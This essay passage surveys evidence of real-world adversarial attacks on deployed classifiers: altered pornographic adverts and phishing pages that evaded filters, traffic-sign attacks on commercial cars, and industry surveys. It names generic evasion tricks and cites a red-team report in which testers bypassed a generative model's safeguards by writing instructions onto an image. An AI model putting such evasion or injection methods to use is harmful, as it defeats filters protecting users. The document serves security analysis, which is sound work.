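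Nobody can calculate a crash rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars, because many of the cars may rarely use FSD and few of their miles are in fog or low sun. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but it would also need the mileage in poor visibility. The count of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told the agency that problems with its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported as a result. In a separate audit, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) questioned Tesla about crashes that it had reported at least several months late. Senator Markey's office adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have sent the data, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the count.

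### Altered images in illicit advertising

People attack deployed image classifiers, and the clearest evidence comes from online advertising. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied pornographic advertisements that sellers had altered to get past the filters of social media sites. Their detector looks for the parts of a picture where the sexual content is least disguised, because customers still have to recognise it. Among 4,042,690 images collected from popular social media, they found more than 4,000 such advertisements.

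The sellers added noise or blur, rotated pictures and covered parts of them. The tampering was obvious to people, but the images still got past widely used filters, including Google's Cloud Vision service and Yahoo's open-source model. In the taxonomy of Gilmer and colleagues, these are content-preserving attacks, because the seller only has to keep the picture attractive to customers.

About one image in a thousand in this collection was an attack. With that share and the figures for the leading CIFAR-10 defence of 2024, Goodfellow's break-even formula implies that a defended filter would be worthwhile only if each successful evasion did at least about 80 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A site that could lose advertisers or break the law might well consider evasions that harmful. But the calculation assumes that the defence stops the attack, and a network trained against changes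 of 8 brightness levels has no particular protection against a rotated picture with a black bar across it. The true share of attacks is probably higher, because the study could count only images its own detector found.

### Phishing pages that fooled a commercial detector

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another company to steal passwords. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined 100 phishing pages by hand to work out why a commercial detector had missed them. The detector used machine learning to judge pages by their appearance.

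The tricks were simple. Some pages had blurred, stretched or cropped logos, while others showed the company's name in a different typeface or left the logo out. None of these changes requires a copy of the model or its gradients. Some may have been accidental, since a criminal who copies a logo badly can produce the same blur as one trying to fool a detector.

We can't estimate the success rate from this sample because it contains only pages that got past the detector. The sample does show which weaknesses criminals were benefiting from, and random tests with blur and cropping would have exposed many of them without a search for the worst case.

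Visible changes to phishing pages mostly don't seem to put victims off. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports a user study with 470 participants, in which most of the altered pages deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. Pages with added spelling mistakes were the main exception. An attacker therefore has little reason to stay within a limit on visible change, as Gilmer and colleagues argued from hypothetical cases in 2018.

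*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by a Microsoft team that attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, reports that simple methods often work as well as gradient-based ones or better. In one case, the testers got past a model's safeguards by writing their instructions on top of an image. Because the testers were Microsoft employees, these results show what is easy to do but give little evidence of how often criminals do it.

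### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

The usual argument about attacks on stop signs is that a vandal has easier options than a subtle pattern. Earlier researchers had mostly tested such patterns on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) made physical versions of published attacks and tested them on the sign-recognition systems of cars on the market.

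Some attacks succeeded every time against one function of a particular car. Most did not carry over to other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than one would expect from the original papers. The attacks were designed without access to the cars' software, so someone who studied one car model closely might do better.

The researchers traced part of the difference to a kind of memory. Many commercial systems, once they have recognised a sign, keep it in memory until the car has passed the place where it stands. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the classifier in every frame of video from the moment the sign becomes readable. To make a false sign appear, one success may be enough. If an attack hides the sign in a share a of frames, or creates a false one in a share b, and the frames are independent, then over k frames

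chance that the sign stays hidden = a^k

chance that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − b)^k

If 50 frames were independent, an attack with a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each frame would hide it in all 50 only 8% of the time, while an attack with a 5% chance of creating a false sign in each frame would succeed at least once 92% of the time. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the true figures would be less extreme. Even so, the memory protects against hidden signs without making the classifier any more robust, so worst-case accuracy on single images could greatly overstate the danger to a car from hidden signs and understate the danger from false ones.

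An attack in these tests succeeded if the car failed to report a sign or reported a false one. Whether the car would then have crashed depends on the driver, the other traffic and whatever else the car uses to decide when to brake. Researchers ran these tests on their own initiative. The results show what an attacker could do to a car, but they are not evidence that anyone has tried it on a public road.

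### What practitioners report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Staff at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. When asked which attack would hurt their organisation most, interviewees most often chose data poisoning (tampering with the training data), followed by theft of the model. The interviews were about how well prepared the organisations were, so they can't give a rate of attacks.

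Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners that question more directly in their survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. A few had encountered attacks on their own systems. Their concerns included unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias that an attacker might introduce into a model. Unreliable decisions worry people with or without an attacker, which may be one reason companies have not treated adversarial examples as a separate problem.

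A larger survey from members of the same group, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), asked 271 practitioners how they used AI, then compared the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied kinds of attack. Each of the six was possible against at least some of the systems in use, but researchers often assumed attackers had more information than an outsider could usually get. For instance, the strongest attacks in the CIFAR-10 literature require the model's weights.

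In *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), the group also collected 32 security incidents involving AI. Many resulted from neglect of ordinary security practices, so the best remedy was often better access control. Because the sample is small and comes from earlier reports and people willing to talk, it helps explain how incidents happen but is nearly useless for estimating how often they do.

Surveys probably undercount evasion more than other attacks. File theft may leave a trace in the access records, but when a filter passes a disguised advertisement, the record shows an ordinary image classified as harmless, and the operator finds the error only if someone rechecks the image. Companies that notice an attack also have reasons not to disclose it. The samples are small too. Even if one organisation in twenty had suffered an attack, a survey of 28 would have about a 24% chance of including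 none of them.

The absence of gradient-based attacks in the records of 2019 or 2022 is weak evidence about 2027. Criminals use blurred logos because they work. If operators trained their detectors on blur and cropping, some attackers would give up and others would look for something better. The better methods are also becoming easier to use. In March 2025, the strongest AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 21% of a set of published defences.

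### Systems with and without an opponent

Nobody was trying to cause the errors in the clinics and the car crashes. A useful test for such systems would use photographs from the rooms and roads where they operate, and would count refusals and late warnings as well as wrong labels. Searching for a worst case is still somewhat useful, because a car needs to cope with the most blinding glare it is likely to meet. But the search should cover conditions that occur, such as low sun on a dusty windscreen. A limit of 8 brightness levels does not describe such conditions.

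Money can also give someone a reason to attack a system. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* that if insurers used a classifier to approve claims, a clinic might alter images to justify a more profitable treatment. The network and the photographs could be the same as in an honest screening programme, but the person submitting the picture would now profit from an error.

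Attackers try to evade pornography and phishing filters every day, so average accuracy on last year's images is a poor predictor of accuracy on next month's. Operators can at least start with the changes that attackers already use, which the two field studies list. They can also retrain on the images that got through, as operators of email filters do. How well this works depends on how quickly they find the evasions, which none of these studies measured.
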